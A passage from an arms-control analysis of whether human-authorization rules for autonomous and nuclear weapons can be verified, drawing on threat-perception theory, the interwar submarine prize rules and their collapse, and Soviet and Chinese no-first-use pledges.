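Scharre and Lamberth suggest that continuous monitoring, or building the permitted functions into hardware, might in principle stop a state from changing the software after an inspection. But a continuous monitor would sit inside the weapon's control system, and armed forces would probably resist that more than a visit. It would also cover only the systems it was attached to, so inspectors would have to be sure that no unmonitored console could fire the same weapon. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that intrusive inspections will remain a weak solution until states can solve the problem of quick updates.

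Supporters of a ban largely accept this conclusion. Gubrud and Altmann, writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, call it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option. They propose checking records after an attack instead. Lin goes further and calls any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command and control fundamentally unverifiable. That judgment may be too strong for drones, because investigators might still establish after a strike who or what approved it. Proof that a nuclear launch had breached an agreement would come too late to be of much use.

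### When a human approves but does not control

Pressing a button is not the same as exercising control, and this fourth premise would hold even if outsiders knew the software perfectly. Several kinds of approval would satisfy a simple human-authorization rule while leaving the human little to decide.

From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, according to Blair, the United States authorized some military commanders in advance to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions closely resembled those built into Perimeter. The American arrangement satisfies a rule that "a human" must authorize the launch, because a commander would give the order, but not a rule that the president must authorize each launch. A fully automatic Perimeter would violate both rules, unless switching it on counts as authorizing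 any launch that follows.

Approval given in advance probably should not count as human authorization of each use. The Soviet preliminary command did not itself launch anything, so, as Podvig observes, the threshold for issuing it was not prohibitively high. Leaders might therefore have given advance approval when they would have refused to order a launch. Outsiders could distinguish advance approval from authorization of each launch only by learning the standing orders.

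The US Defense Department's 2012 directive defines selecting a target as determining that "an individual target or a specific group of targets" is to be engaged. Gubrud and Altmann ask whether the operator must move a cursor over each target, or whether it is enough to say "Go" when the screen shows only one group. If software has assembled a group of 200 vehicles, one click could authorize 200 attacks. A record of the click would show that a human approved the group, but not whether they had looked at every vehicle in it.

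Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". That would rule out empty approvals. Taken literally, it would also rule out most modern sensors, which process their data before anyone sees it. An agreement would need a looser standard, and the parties would then have to argue about how much machine assistance to allow.

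An officer who approves 400 targets in an eight-hour shift has an average of 72 seconds for each. That may be plenty if analysts have already studied the targets for days, but far too little if software found them that morning. A minimum review time would be easy to write into an agreement and to check in a log, but an officer could comply by waiting without reviewing the target. The number of refusals is no better as a test, because if the officer approved all 400 targets, the software may have been very accurate or the officer may have stopped checking.

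Some of the nuclear pledges would let AI software alone judge whether an attack is under way. The leader who then decides is technically in the loop but, as Lin points out, has no other information to go on. People also tend to defer too much to a computer's conclusions, which is known as automation bias. Lin supports this point with a consulting firm's web page and a magazine article rather than experiments, so the evidence does not show how often a leader or an officer would defer in a nuclear crisis. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, warn that operators may also make the opposite error, distrusting a system that is working correctly and hesitating when speed matters.

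The best evidence that people don't always obey their machines comes from the Soviet Union. On September 26, 1983, a computer reported that a satellite had detected several missile launches from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, found that the satellite's visual picture did not confirm the launches, and reported a false alarm. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet command centers an order to go on combat alert. The staff at all but one recognized the mistake and ignored the order, as Podvig recounts.

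But these officers had good reasons for doubt, because they knew that their equipment often failed, and Petrov also had a picture to compare with the computer's conclusion. A more reliable AI system would give its operators fewer reasons to question it, and if it combined all the sensor data into one assessment, they might have nothing to compare it with. Lin gives the example of a false alarm in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer. Lin argues that an AI system using only the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real one; someone had to look beyond that data to find the error.

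Saltini and Pan propose estimating the probability that every safeguard fails, which can show how much a human check reduces the risk. Suppose false attack data appear once a year, backup systems fail to catch them one time in 1,000, and human operators miss one in 100 of the errors that remain. A false warning would then reach the leader about once in 100,000 years. If the operators instead accept whatever the screen shows, one would reach the leader about once in 1,000 years. A visiting inspector would find the same computers, staff and rule requiring human approval in either case.

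## Capabilities and intentions in judging a threat

When inspectors cannot tell whether a person really decides, a government has to judge a rival on broader evidence of what the rival can do and plans to do. Intelligence analysts and scholars of international relations call these capability and intention. Capability covers a state's forces, including how many weapons it has, how well they work and how soon it could use them. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (International Security, 2015), the political scientist Sebastian Rosato defines intentions as plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term.

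Plans differ from the motives behind them. A state might plan to seize a neighbor's port out of greed, or out of fear that a rival will use the port first. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Keren Yarhi-Milo, 2013) sorts states' intentions into three kinds. Expansionist states are determined to extend their power, opportunistic states would like to but will not sacrifice much to do so, and status quo states want only to keep their position.

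Intelligence services have usually found capabilities easier to judge than intentions. George Tenet, a former US director of central intelligence, said they were "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". Mark Lowenthal, whom Yarhi-Milo also quotes, says armed forces are hard to hide because they live in identifiable garrisons, usually in large numbers, and must exercise from time to time.

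### Singer's formula

In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer combined the two ideas in an article called *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because Singer multiplied the two factors, the threat is small if either one is low. British missiles could destroy American cities, but few Americans worry about them. Robert Jervis used much the same factors in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), namely the harm an opponent can inflict and the perceived probability that the opponent will inflict it.

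In this formula, capability can be measured by the number of missiles a state has, and intent by the chance that it will attack within ten years. Country A has 400 missiles and a 5 percent chance of attacking, for a score of 20. Country B has 50 missiles and a 60 percent chance, for a score of 30. B is the greater threat, although it has an eighth as many missiles.

Now suppose an observer can say only that A's chance of attacking is between 1 and 50 percent. A's score could be anywhere from 4 to 200, so the observer no longer knows which country is more dangerous. A cautious observer might assume the worst and set both countries' chances at 100 percent. The scores would then be 400 and 50, making A look eight times as dangerous as B. Ignoring intent in this way amounts to assuming that every state has the most hostile intent possible.

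The formula also helps explain why governments that distrust each other like capability limits. If a treaty halves A's missiles, it halves the threat from A, whatever A intends.

### The case for judging capabilities alone

Even in a democracy, Rosato argues, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and those people want to keep the plans secret. A government planning an attack also wants to look peaceful, while a peaceful government may want to look aggressive so that others leave it alone. Even a correct judgment of a government's intentions may become outdated, because new leaders come to power and existing ones rethink their plans when technology or the balance of power shifts.

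Rosato also rejects the usual indirect clues to a state's intentions. Scholars with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or domination, so its neighbors had little hope of knowing at the time. A state could try to prove it is peaceful by buying only defensive weapons, but governments at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

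The argument is stronger because a state that trusts an aggressor may lose a war, while one that distrusts a peaceful neighbor may only waste money on weapons. Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, denies that states can signal their intentions meaningfully. He adds that even if no rival looks dangerous today, a state can never be certain that this will last. In a world where some great powers act recklessly, a state's best protection is to be especially powerful.

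### What goes wrong with counting forces

Distrust can do harm beyond the money spent on weapons, because weapons that make one state feel safer usually make others feel less safe. Scholars call this the security dilemma, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examines how states might cooperate despite it. Singer's formula shows how the dilemma can feed an arms race. Suppose A, out of fear, doubles its force from 400 missiles to 800. If B still puts the chance of an attack at 5 percent, A's score doubles from 20 to 40. But if B takes the new missiles as a sign of hostility and raises its estimate to 10 percent, the score rises to 80. B then has a reason to build more missiles, which A may in turn take as a sign of hostility.

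Rosato accepts that uncertainty produces such spirals, but thinks great powers can hardly avoid them. Charles Glaser, a leading critic of this pessimism, thinks the right policy depends on the opponent's motives. Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that deterrence is the standard answer to a greedy state, but that an insecure state is harder to answer. If a state armed out of fear, more threats may frighten it into arming further. Assuming the worst is therefore cautious only if the opponent is greedy. According to the lecture slides *Uncertainty*, Jack Levy concluded in 1983 that the most common way to misjudge an adversary's intentions is to overestimate its hostility. Levy attributed this partly to worst-case analysis and to inferring intentions from capabilities.

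Analysts also misjudge capabilities. In the late 1950s many American officials and politicians feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would pull far ahead in long-range missiles. In September 1961 a US National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers, and the United States turned out to be ahead. According to Yarhi-Milo, American intelligence overestimated Soviet strategic forces again in the 1980s and partly for that reason overstated Soviet hostility. Some of the reasoning was circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions.

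Counting can also lead analysts to underestimate a threat. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but Germany invaded Poland in September 1939.

### What leaders and intelligence services actually used

Yarhi-Milo went through more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to find out which evidence observers relied on. The study covers British judgments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American judgments of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. In all three cases, intelligence services inferred intentions mainly from military forces, while political leaders relied on behavior and their own impressions of the people they met.

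In February 1978, for example, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, gave the president a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant. The table did not include the Soviet military buildup, although the buildup would have supported Brzezinski's hawkish view. Carter came to see the Soviet Union as expansionist only after it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance saw the same invasion as an aberration.

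Reagan changed his mind in the opposite direction. By mid-1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had accepted American terms for the INF Treaty, begun to withdraw from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections. Reagan had also come to like and trust Gorbachev over four summit meetings. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger saw none of this as evidence of peaceful intentions. The intelligence agencies kept describing Gorbachev's initiatives as tactical and did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan.

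Gorbachev's behavior seems to have been a better guide in 1988 than the size of his army, though Yarhi-Milo did not set out to establish who was right, and all three cases involve democracies judging dictatorships. Personal impressions have a worse record. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain decided that Hitler would keep his word. Some cabinet ministers rightly put more weight on the promises Hitler had already broken.

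In 1937 Nevile Henderson, Britain's ambassador in Berlin, proposed a more formal test. He was inclined to doubt that Germany had aggressive intentions toward Britain unless it went back on the 1935 agreement limiting the size of its navy. Britain could not check Germany's intentions, so the test used a capability limit, which it could check, as a warning. The warning came too late, because Germany renounced the agreement only in April 1939, a month after occupying Prague.

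### How much anyone can know about intentions

Glaser was one of four scholars who replied to Rosato in a published exchange (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues 2015, *Correspondence*). In Glaser's theory, as summarized in *Books by Charles L. Glaser*, what a state knows about its adversary's motives can matter as much as material factors such as weapons. The theory does not require states to be certain of those motives. Rosato shows that states cannot be confident about one another's intentions, but they may still be able to learn something about them.

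Suppose an observer thinks a rival is as likely to be hostile as peaceful, and the rival then withdraws its army from a neighboring country. If 80 percent of peaceful states would do this but only 20 percent of hostile states would, the chance that the rival is hostile falls from 50 percent to 20 percent. The observer may still be wrong, but it has a good reason to spend less on defense.

Such evidence is weaker when a hostile state would act the same way. If 70 percent of hostile states would also withdraw, the chance that the state is hostile falls only to about 47 percent. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that this is a particular problem with rising powers, which have good reason to cooperate while they are weak, whatever they want later. In the early 2000s China mostly cooperated with institutions led by the United States, but American observers could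 not tell whether it would continue once it was stronger. Yoder concludes that showing peaceful intentions is difficult but possible.

The end of the Cold War is hard for Rosato to explain, since Reagan became much less suspicious. Rosato argues in a later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), that the two superpowers still mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage. The American intelligence estimates of 1988 support that claim, but Reagan's statements do not. Since the president and the intelligence agencies believed different things, it may be a mistake to ask what "the United States" believed.

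### Where automation limits fit

A human-authorization rule is a standing arrangement inside an organization. It does not limit equipment, and it is not a leader's private plan, because no leader can carry it out without programmers, code holders and crews. Among familiar categories, it is closest to military doctrine, which Yarhi-Milo tests in *US Decision Makers’ Perceptions of Soviet Intentions* as an indicator of intentions separate from both capabilities and behavior.

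Standing arrangements leave more traces than private plans. Staffing a console at all hours takes 168 hours of work a week, or a little over four full-time people. A force with 100 consoles and two operators at each would need about 840 trained people, before allowing for leave and illness. All of them would know the procedure, and the force would have courses, manuals, duty rosters and written orders. A spy has far more chances to learn about such an arrangement than about a war plan known to a handful of officials.

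But these traces mostly show that a force could follow the rule. The operators might stay at their consoles after someone had switched the weapons to automatic.

The evidence may also fail to persuade anyone. Yarhi-Milo expects leaders to give little weight to dry material such as doctrinal manuals, even when it is very reliable, and intelligence services prefer evidence about weapons they can count. A duty roster is less vivid than a summit meeting and seems less precise than a missile count.

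Singer's formula leaves out much of the danger that these rules address. If a state has 400 missiles and no intention of using them, its score is zero, but an automatic system could still launch them after a false alarm. One way to repair the formula is to add *U*, the chance of an attack that no leader intended, to the chance of an intended one, *I*. With *C* for capability, and as long as both chances are small, this gives

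threat = *C* × (*I* + *U*)

If *I* and *U* are both 1 percent, unintended attacks make up half the threat. Trusting the other side's leaders completely would remove only the threat of intended attacks.

### An automatic mode that stays off

The table starts with a force that has built an automatic mode and has standing orders to keep it off, then compares this with three possible changes. The force has the same equipment in all four rows, so it would violate a ban on possessing an automatic mode in all of them.

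| Situation | Leaders' intention | Standing arrangement | Does the force follow a human-authorization rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mode stays off, as ordered | Keep it off | A human approves each launch | Yes |
| Leaders secretly decide to turn it on in the next crisis | Turn it on later | No change | Yes, until the crisis |
| An officer turns it on against orders | Keep it off | Orders unchanged, but the officer ignores them | No |
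| New orders let officers turn it on if they lose contact with the capital | Keep it off in normal times | Changed | Depends on the wording |

The second and third rows show why the arrangement needs a category of its own. In the second, the leaders' intention has changed but the force still follows the rule. In the third, the leaders want to keep the rule but the force breaks it. An observer who judged only capabilities would treat all four cases alike and give the force no credit for keeping the mode off.

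An order to keep a mode off may be only an intention on paper, depending on how many people and steps it takes to reverse it. If one commander can turn the mode on from a keyboard, the order gives a rival little more assurance than a promise would. But the arrangement is almost as durable as equipment if turning on the mode requires new software at every launcher and months of retraining, and a rival might then notice the change in time to respond.

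## Submarine rules between the world wars: limits on use, not possession

Between the two world wars, the leading naval powers agreed that their submarines would not sink merchant ships without warning. Each could still build submarines, stock torpedoes and train crews, so the agreement depended on what captains did once a war began. The agreement limited use rather than automation, but a navy could abandon it as quickly as it could an automation limit, by sending a message.

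### What the prize rules asked of a submarine

The agreement applied the customary "prize" rules, which navies had developed for surface warships, to submarines. A warship could fire on an enemy warship without warning, but it had to deal with a merchant ship in steps:

1. Warn the ship and give it a chance to stop.
2. Send sailors aboard to examine its papers and cargo.
3. If it belongs to the enemy or carries contraband (goods that help the enemy's war effort), seize the cargo or the ship, and put a crew aboard to sail it to port.
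4. If that is impossible, sink the ship in some circumstances, but only after making sure that everyone aboard is safe.

Lawyers disagreed about whether a warship could ever sink a neutral ship. In the British view, a captor who could not bring the ship to port had to let it go, but other countries did not generally accept this, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1935).

A cruiser could follow these steps fairly safely, but a submarine depended on staying hidden. It had to surface to give a warning, and a merchant ship could then ram it or sink it with a single gun. It had few sailors to spare for a captured ship and no room for the crew of a sunken one. A 1932 U.S. Naval Institute article concluded that an ordinary submarine could not, without help, provide a place of safety in the open sea.

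The First World War had already exposed these problems. German submarines mostly followed the rules at first, as Scharre and Lamberth recount. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913. It said the guns were purely defensive, but it told its captains they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In February 1915 Germany declared a war zone around the British Isles in which it would sink merchant ships without warning. That May a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing more than 1,000 people, including 128 Americans. After American protests, Germany ordered its captains in August not to sink passenger ships without first giving a warning and providing for the safety of the people aboard. It returned to unrestricted submarine warfare in early 1917, and the United States entered the war in April.

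### Rules on use and limits on tonnage

At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed banning submarines. France and other countries replied that the problem was how navies used them. The conference therefore produced a treaty that kept submarines legal but bound them to the prize rules. The treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it.

The naval powers tried again in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Its Article 22, which Wilson (1941) quotes in *The Submarine and Place of Safety*, barred warships from sinking a merchant ship "without having first placed passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety", unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near enough.

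Most of the treaty expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 had no end date. That November its five signatories (the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan) reaffirmed it in the London Protocol and invited other states to join. Germany joined first, and 34 more states followed within a year or two, for a total of 40. Hoffman's *Legal Aspects of Submarine Warfare* puts the eventual number at 48.

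Italy broke the rule within a year by using submarines to attack merchant ships in the Mediterranean during the Spanish Civil War. Britain had a powerful navy and was losing ships, but was unwilling to act until September 1937, according to the Naval Submarine League's *The Nyon Arrangement*. That month, nine states agreed to treat such attacks as piracy.

The same conferences also limited the size of navies, which outsiders could check much more easily. A separate Washington treaty of 1922 fixed the total tonnage of battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers in a ratio of 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 for Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. The treaty had no verification clause. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that the parties may have assumed they could watch one another build large warships.

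Japan resented its share and withdrew from the renewal talks, announcing that it would let the limits expire. Britain, France and the United States then agreed on new limits, with a clause that would raise them if Japan stayed out. Japan's rivals therefore had a warning and a planned response. The submarine rule remained legally in force, but navies abandoned it through internal orders.

### Germany loosens the rule

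On September 3, 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow the prize rules. By the next day the submarine U-30 had sunk the British liner Athenia, against orders. The submarine's commander had mistaken the liner in the dark for an auxiliary cruiser, a civilian ship converted for naval use. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, later admitted that the Germans had altered U-30's log for political reasons. The admission appears in the Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*, a report by three American officers who followed the trial.

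Over the next five months Germany removed the protection of one group of ships after another.

| Date | Ships that German submarines could now attack without warning |
|---|---|
| September 21, 1939 | Ships without lights at night in the English Channel |
| September 24 | Ships that used their radios when ordered to stop |
| October 17 | Enemy merchant ships in general, but not yet passenger liners |
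| October 29 | Passenger ships under escort |
| November 17 | Armed enemy passenger liners |
| Early January 1940 | Greek ships around Britain, and ships of any nationality in part of the Bristol Channel |
| January 18 | Most ships near enemy coasts where Germany could blame a mine |
| February | Neutral ships bound for enemy ports |

Britain had also made the rule harder to follow. It ordered merchant ships to report every submarine they sighted, announced on September 24 that it would soon arm them all, and a week later told them to ram submarines if they could. German radio called the arming "a direct violation of international law", according to *Legal Rights in the War at Sea* (1939), a British text from the first weeks of the war. Article 22 did not forbid merchant ships to carry guns or radios, but a ship that reported submarines to the navy was acting as a scout, and a submarine captain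 had good reason to fear it.

Germany hid some of its submarine attacks. In waters shallow enough for mines, captains had orders to fire only when nobody would see the torpedo's wake, and to falsify their logs. Germany could then tell neutral governments that their ships had struck mines.

### The American order

At 5:52 p.m. Washington time on December 7, 1941, hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. Stark and his chief war planner, Rear Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, had been moving toward this decision for a year, although it looked like a response to the attack.

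HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of a book by the naval officer and historian Joel Holwitt, describes how the US Navy moved toward unrestricted submarine warfare before the war with Japan began. A war plan of December 1940 let fleet commanders bar merchant ships from certain areas and capture intruders, but not sink them. In February 1941 Stark told Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, to assume that Japan's military controlled all merchant shipping in those areas. By September Stark and Turner had decided to order unrestricted warfare as soon as war began, without waiting for Japan to break the rules. In October Turner sent word that Hart would receive permission within a week of the outbreak of war, and on November 27 Stark told Hart that it would come as soon as war broke out.

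Few people knew about the order. A Naval War College memorandum had recommended unrestricted warfare in March, and the General Board, which advised the navy's leadership, had rejected it. Stark kept the memorandum anyway. Wisecup (2010) reports in *Execute Against Japan*, another review of the book, that Stark did not ask the State Department for approval because he knew it would refuse. Holwitt found no document showing that Stark or Turner discussed the order with the secretary of the navy or with President Roosevelt. HistoryNet's reviewer accepts this but hesitates to rule out a conversation, because Roosevelt followed naval affairs closely and liked to be able to deny things.

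The crews were still practicing against fast, armored warships, and many commanders believed that other navies could hunt them down as pirates if they torpedoed merchant ships without warning. Holwitt (2009), in *Execute Against Japan*, quotes Dick Voge, a submarine commander who found the order as startling as the Japanese attack: "Neither by training nor indoctrination were the submarines prepared to wage unrestricted warfare."

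The first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol carried written permission to break Article 22. The navy never changed the rule, and its instructions on the law of naval warfare, reissued in April 1944, still required submariners to obey it. The navy also set no new limits to replace the old ones. When Slade Cutter, one of its most successful captains, had sunk three fishing boats in three days and asked his admiral whether to continue, the admiral told him to let his conscience be his guide.

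### Dönitz at Nuremberg

After the war, the Allies tried Dönitz at Nuremberg, partly for breaking the 1936 Protocol. The judges declined to convict him for attacking armed British merchant ships, but found that he had violated the Protocol by ordering submarines to sink neutral ships without warning in Germany's declared zones and by forbidding submarine crews to rescue survivors. The defense argued that a rescue would have endangered the submarine. The judges replied that a captain who could not rescue a ship's crew had to let the ship go.

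Dönitz's lawyer was allowed to send written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet. Nimitz answered that the United States had attacked merchant ships without warning in its declared war zones from its first day in the war, sparing only hospital ships and ships promised safe passage. American submarines generally did not rescue survivors if doing so would put the submarine in undue danger or interfere with its mission. Nimitz added that Japanese merchant ships were usually armed and attacked submarines whenever they could.

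The judges cited these answers, along with a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. They upheld the submarine rule and found that Dönitz had broken it, but because of this evidence they did not base his sentence on those breaches. He received ten years for his other offenses.

### Three explanations for the collapse

In a 1935 article, Hyman Rickover, who later led the development of American nuclear submarines, criticized the treaty. According to HistoryNet's summary, he objected that it gave armed merchant ships the same protection as unarmed ones, and predicted that navies would therefore ignore it. Scharre and Lamberth argue that the rules suited surface warships but were nearly impossible for submarines to follow. They add that the rules drew no clear line, because submarines could attack merchant ships in some circumstances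 but not others. A rule that submarines could attack only warships would have been simpler.

A submarine captain could always obey the rule, as the Nuremberg judges pointed out, by letting the merchant ship go. But he usually could not obey it and still cut off the enemy's supplies. Under prewar American doctrine, submarines were not to try to stop and search a lone merchant ship, because it might be armed. Japan had few convoys until 1944, so Holwitt reckons that the United States could hardly have attacked Japanese trade at all under this doctrine. Obeying the rule would have deprived the United States of one of its most effective weapons. Japan began the war with about 6.3 million tons of merchant shipping, and American submarines sank about 4.8 million tons.

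Dönitz claimed in his defense that each German step was retaliation for a British breach. The American officers at his trial found some substance in this, since Britain announced early in the war that it would arm its merchant ships. But they thought the evidence on timing was unclear, and that Germany was eager to escape the treaty anyway. Germany's secrecy also weakens the claim, because a government that retaliates to deter further breaches has little reason to attribute its own attacks to mines.

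Retaliation explains the American decision even less well. Japan sank an unarmed American merchant ship within minutes of the attack on Pearl Harbor, but Stark and Turner had decided months earlier and probably did not know about the sinking when they sent the order. Germany's conduct may still have made it easier for them to justify breaking the rule.

In *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1996) compares three kinds of warfare that states had agreed to limit before the Second World War: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of cities and the use of gas. Only the limit on gas held. Legro attributes the difference largely to the beliefs and customs of military services, which shaped what their governments wanted.

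The American case supports this only in part. A small group of naval officers made the decision, and civilian leaders may have had no say in it. But Merrill surveyed articles published in the US Naval Institute's journal between the wars and found that they rarely discussed submarine attacks on trade. If training and habit had decided the matter, American submarines would have gone on hunting warships. The military value of sinking merchant ships seems to explain the decision better, at least for the United States, although service culture may help explain why some navies recognized that value sooner than others.

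### Whether better verification would have helped

Governments seldom had trouble finding out that submarines were sinking merchant ships. Ships sent distress calls or failed to arrive, and survivors could describe what had happened. Faked logs and false claims that a ship had hit a mine might cast doubt on particular sinkings, but they could not hide a campaign against hundreds of ships.

The response changed between the wars. In 1915 Germany held back partly because it feared the United States. In 1939 the United States barred its own ships from the waters around Britain, and Germany declared its own danger zone over the same waters. Holwitt argues that by giving up its rights as a neutral, the United States helped make Germany's campaign possible. By Nitze's standard, detection was quick enough, but nobody was ready to respond in a way that would have stopped Germany.

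The plans to abandon the rule were much harder to detect. If Japanese inspectors had visited an American submarine base in November 1941, they would have found crews training to fight warships and a manual that contained Article 22. Both were genuine, but they would have misled the inspectors. To discover the plans, Japan would have needed Stark's letters to Hart or an informant among a few senior officers.

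Even that knowledge might not have helped Japan much. The order took effect at once, but American submarines sank only 180 ships in 1942, compared with 335 in 1943 and 603 in 1944. Faulty torpedoes caused much of the delay, and Holwitt also blames cautious commanders and unrealistic peacetime tactics. Japan therefore had about two years to protect its shipping after the rule had openly collapsed, but it did not start systematic convoys until March 1944.

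### Lessons for human authorization

A government that promises to require human authorization could plan to drop the rule in wartime, even while its crews sincerely train to follow it. Training and manuals would then be poor evidence of what the government will do in war, as they were for the US Navy in 1941. The temptation to drop the rule would be greatest where it takes away a weapon's main advantage, which was stealth for submarines and would be speed for some autonomous weapons.

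An opponent could also make the rule harder to follow without breaking it. Guns and radios on British merchant ships made it dangerous for submarines to surface, and jamming could create a similar problem for drones. A drone that loses its radio link cannot receive approval to attack, so its owner must either call off the attack or let the drone proceed without approval. Negotiators could settle in advance what a drone must do when its link fails, whereas Article 22 left the equivalent problem of armed merchant ships unresolved.

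The comparison has limits. Survivors could report that a submarine had attacked without warning, but survivors of a drone strike cannot tell whether a person approved it. Neutral countries also had reason to investigate and protest submarine attacks, because their own ships and citizens were at sea. Few outsiders have a similar stake in how another country's army approves its attacks.

A human-authorization rule may be easier to obey in some settings than the submarine rules were. A submarine had no room for a freighter's crew, whereas a nuclear command system can usually put an officer between the computer and the launch. But the submarine campaigns did their damage over months and years, leaving time for a response that a nuclear launch would not allow.

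## Nuclear and biological pledges that others could not check

Outsiders could learn that a submarine had sunk a freighter from survivors' reports and the ship's failure to arrive. They had much less evidence about four later kinds of promise: not to use nuclear weapons first, not to aim missiles at each other, not to make biological weapons, and to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons from the field. None of these promises came with inspections that could have shown whether a government was keeping it. Much of what outsiders now know about them comes from defectors, retired officers and the files of a state that no longer exists.

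### No first use

On October 16, 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. In 1982, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told the United Nations that his government "assumes an obligation not to be the first to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*.

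Nobody can see a state break such a pledge until a nuclear war begins. Before then, outsiders can only look at how the state deploys its weapons and what its forces practice, and the Soviet Union kept most of that practice secret. After Germany reunified in October 1990, its government took over the East German army's records, about 25,000 of which dealt with war planning by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The German Defense Ministry reported on them in February 1992, and an English translation of the report appeared in Békés and Kramer (1992), *Cold War International History Project Bulletin*.

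The files showed that the alliance had rehearsed nuclear strikes on Western Europe both as a surprise first strike and as a response. In a 1980 exercise, Soviet and East German forces planned to use about 840 short-range nuclear weapons: 205 missiles for the armies, 380 shorter-range missiles for the divisions and 255 bombs. Documents from other member states supported these findings. The National Security Archive's *Soviets Planned Nuclear First Strike to Preempt West, Documents Show* (2005) concluded that the alliance had long planned to use nuclear weapons first, apparently to forestall a NATO attack.

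But the main documents behind that conclusion date from 1977 and 1978, and the big exercise took place in 1980. This evidence of the alliance's plans all predates Brezhnev's pledge, so it can't show whether the alliance later broke it.

The evidence from after 1982 is mixed. For some time after 1981, the East German exercise files contain no operational plans for using nuclear weapons, and such plans reappear only in 1988. That gap fits the pledge, but it may mean little, because the army destroyed many of its files and former East German officials said they had learned nothing about real Soviet planning outside the exercises. In 1983 the alliance's commander, Marshal Viktor Kulikov, was still telling officers that a future war would involve every weapon of mass destruction. That November, Soviet crews in East Germany loaded jets with nuclear bombs because they feared that a NATO exercise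 might be cover for an attack, according to The War Zone's *New Docs Show 1983 NATO Exercise Led To The Soviets Arming 100*. A state that meant to keep its pledge could still have warned its officers and armed its jets in this way, since it would need to be ready to retaliate.

Part of the dispute is about what "first" means. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarizes the 1995 Pentagon study by Hines and colleagues, which drew on interviews with Soviet officers. Its analysts thought readers of the East German files had confused a first strike with preemption, an attack on an enemy already preparing to launch. According to the interviews, the Soviet Union followed a no-first-use policy from the mid-1970s, yet preemption remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. Both can be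 true only if Soviet planners did not count preemption as first use.

The distinction would matter little to the country attacked, because the first nuclear explosion would still be Soviet. The distinction would also depend on whether Soviet intelligence had read NATO's preparations correctly, which it may not have done in November 1983. American analysts doubted that the pledge had removed the option of first use. In a 1986 assessment released through the National Security Archive, they judged that Soviet leaders would approve first use only to preempt large-scale nuclear use by NATO or to avoid general defeat, and that Warsaw Pact planners took only the first reason seriously.

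The opened files therefore show that the army had trained to use nuclear weapons first and that the 1982 pledge did not specify whether preemption was allowed, but they do not show that Moscow was lying. The Warsaw Pact wrote no first use into its common doctrine in May 1987, as Streletz reported to the East German leader in *Letter, Fritz Streletz to Comrade Erich Honecker* (1987). Russia publicly dropped the policy, first in a draft military doctrine in May 1992 and then officially in November 1993.

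### China's stored warheads

China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first is still in force. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that Beijing restated it in a white paper on November 27, 2025. Some physical evidence also supports the pledge. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports that China keeps nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes as consistent with no first use.

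Storing warheads apart from missiles makes a sudden first strike harder, because crews would first have to move the warheads and mount them, and a rival might notice. A state that planned only to retaliate could accept the delay if it expected enough warheads to survive an attack.

However, storing warheads apart from missiles is evidence of how quickly a country could launch them, not of whether it would use them first. A government that decided in the third week of a war to use nuclear weapons first would have plenty of time to mount the warheads. Outsiders are also partly guessing about how many warheads are stored this way. Kristensen (2026) estimates that about 34 warheads might be on Chinese missiles, out of roughly 600 assigned to China's forces, but calls this considerably uncertain. The estimate rests partly on what American officials have said privately about submarine patrols.

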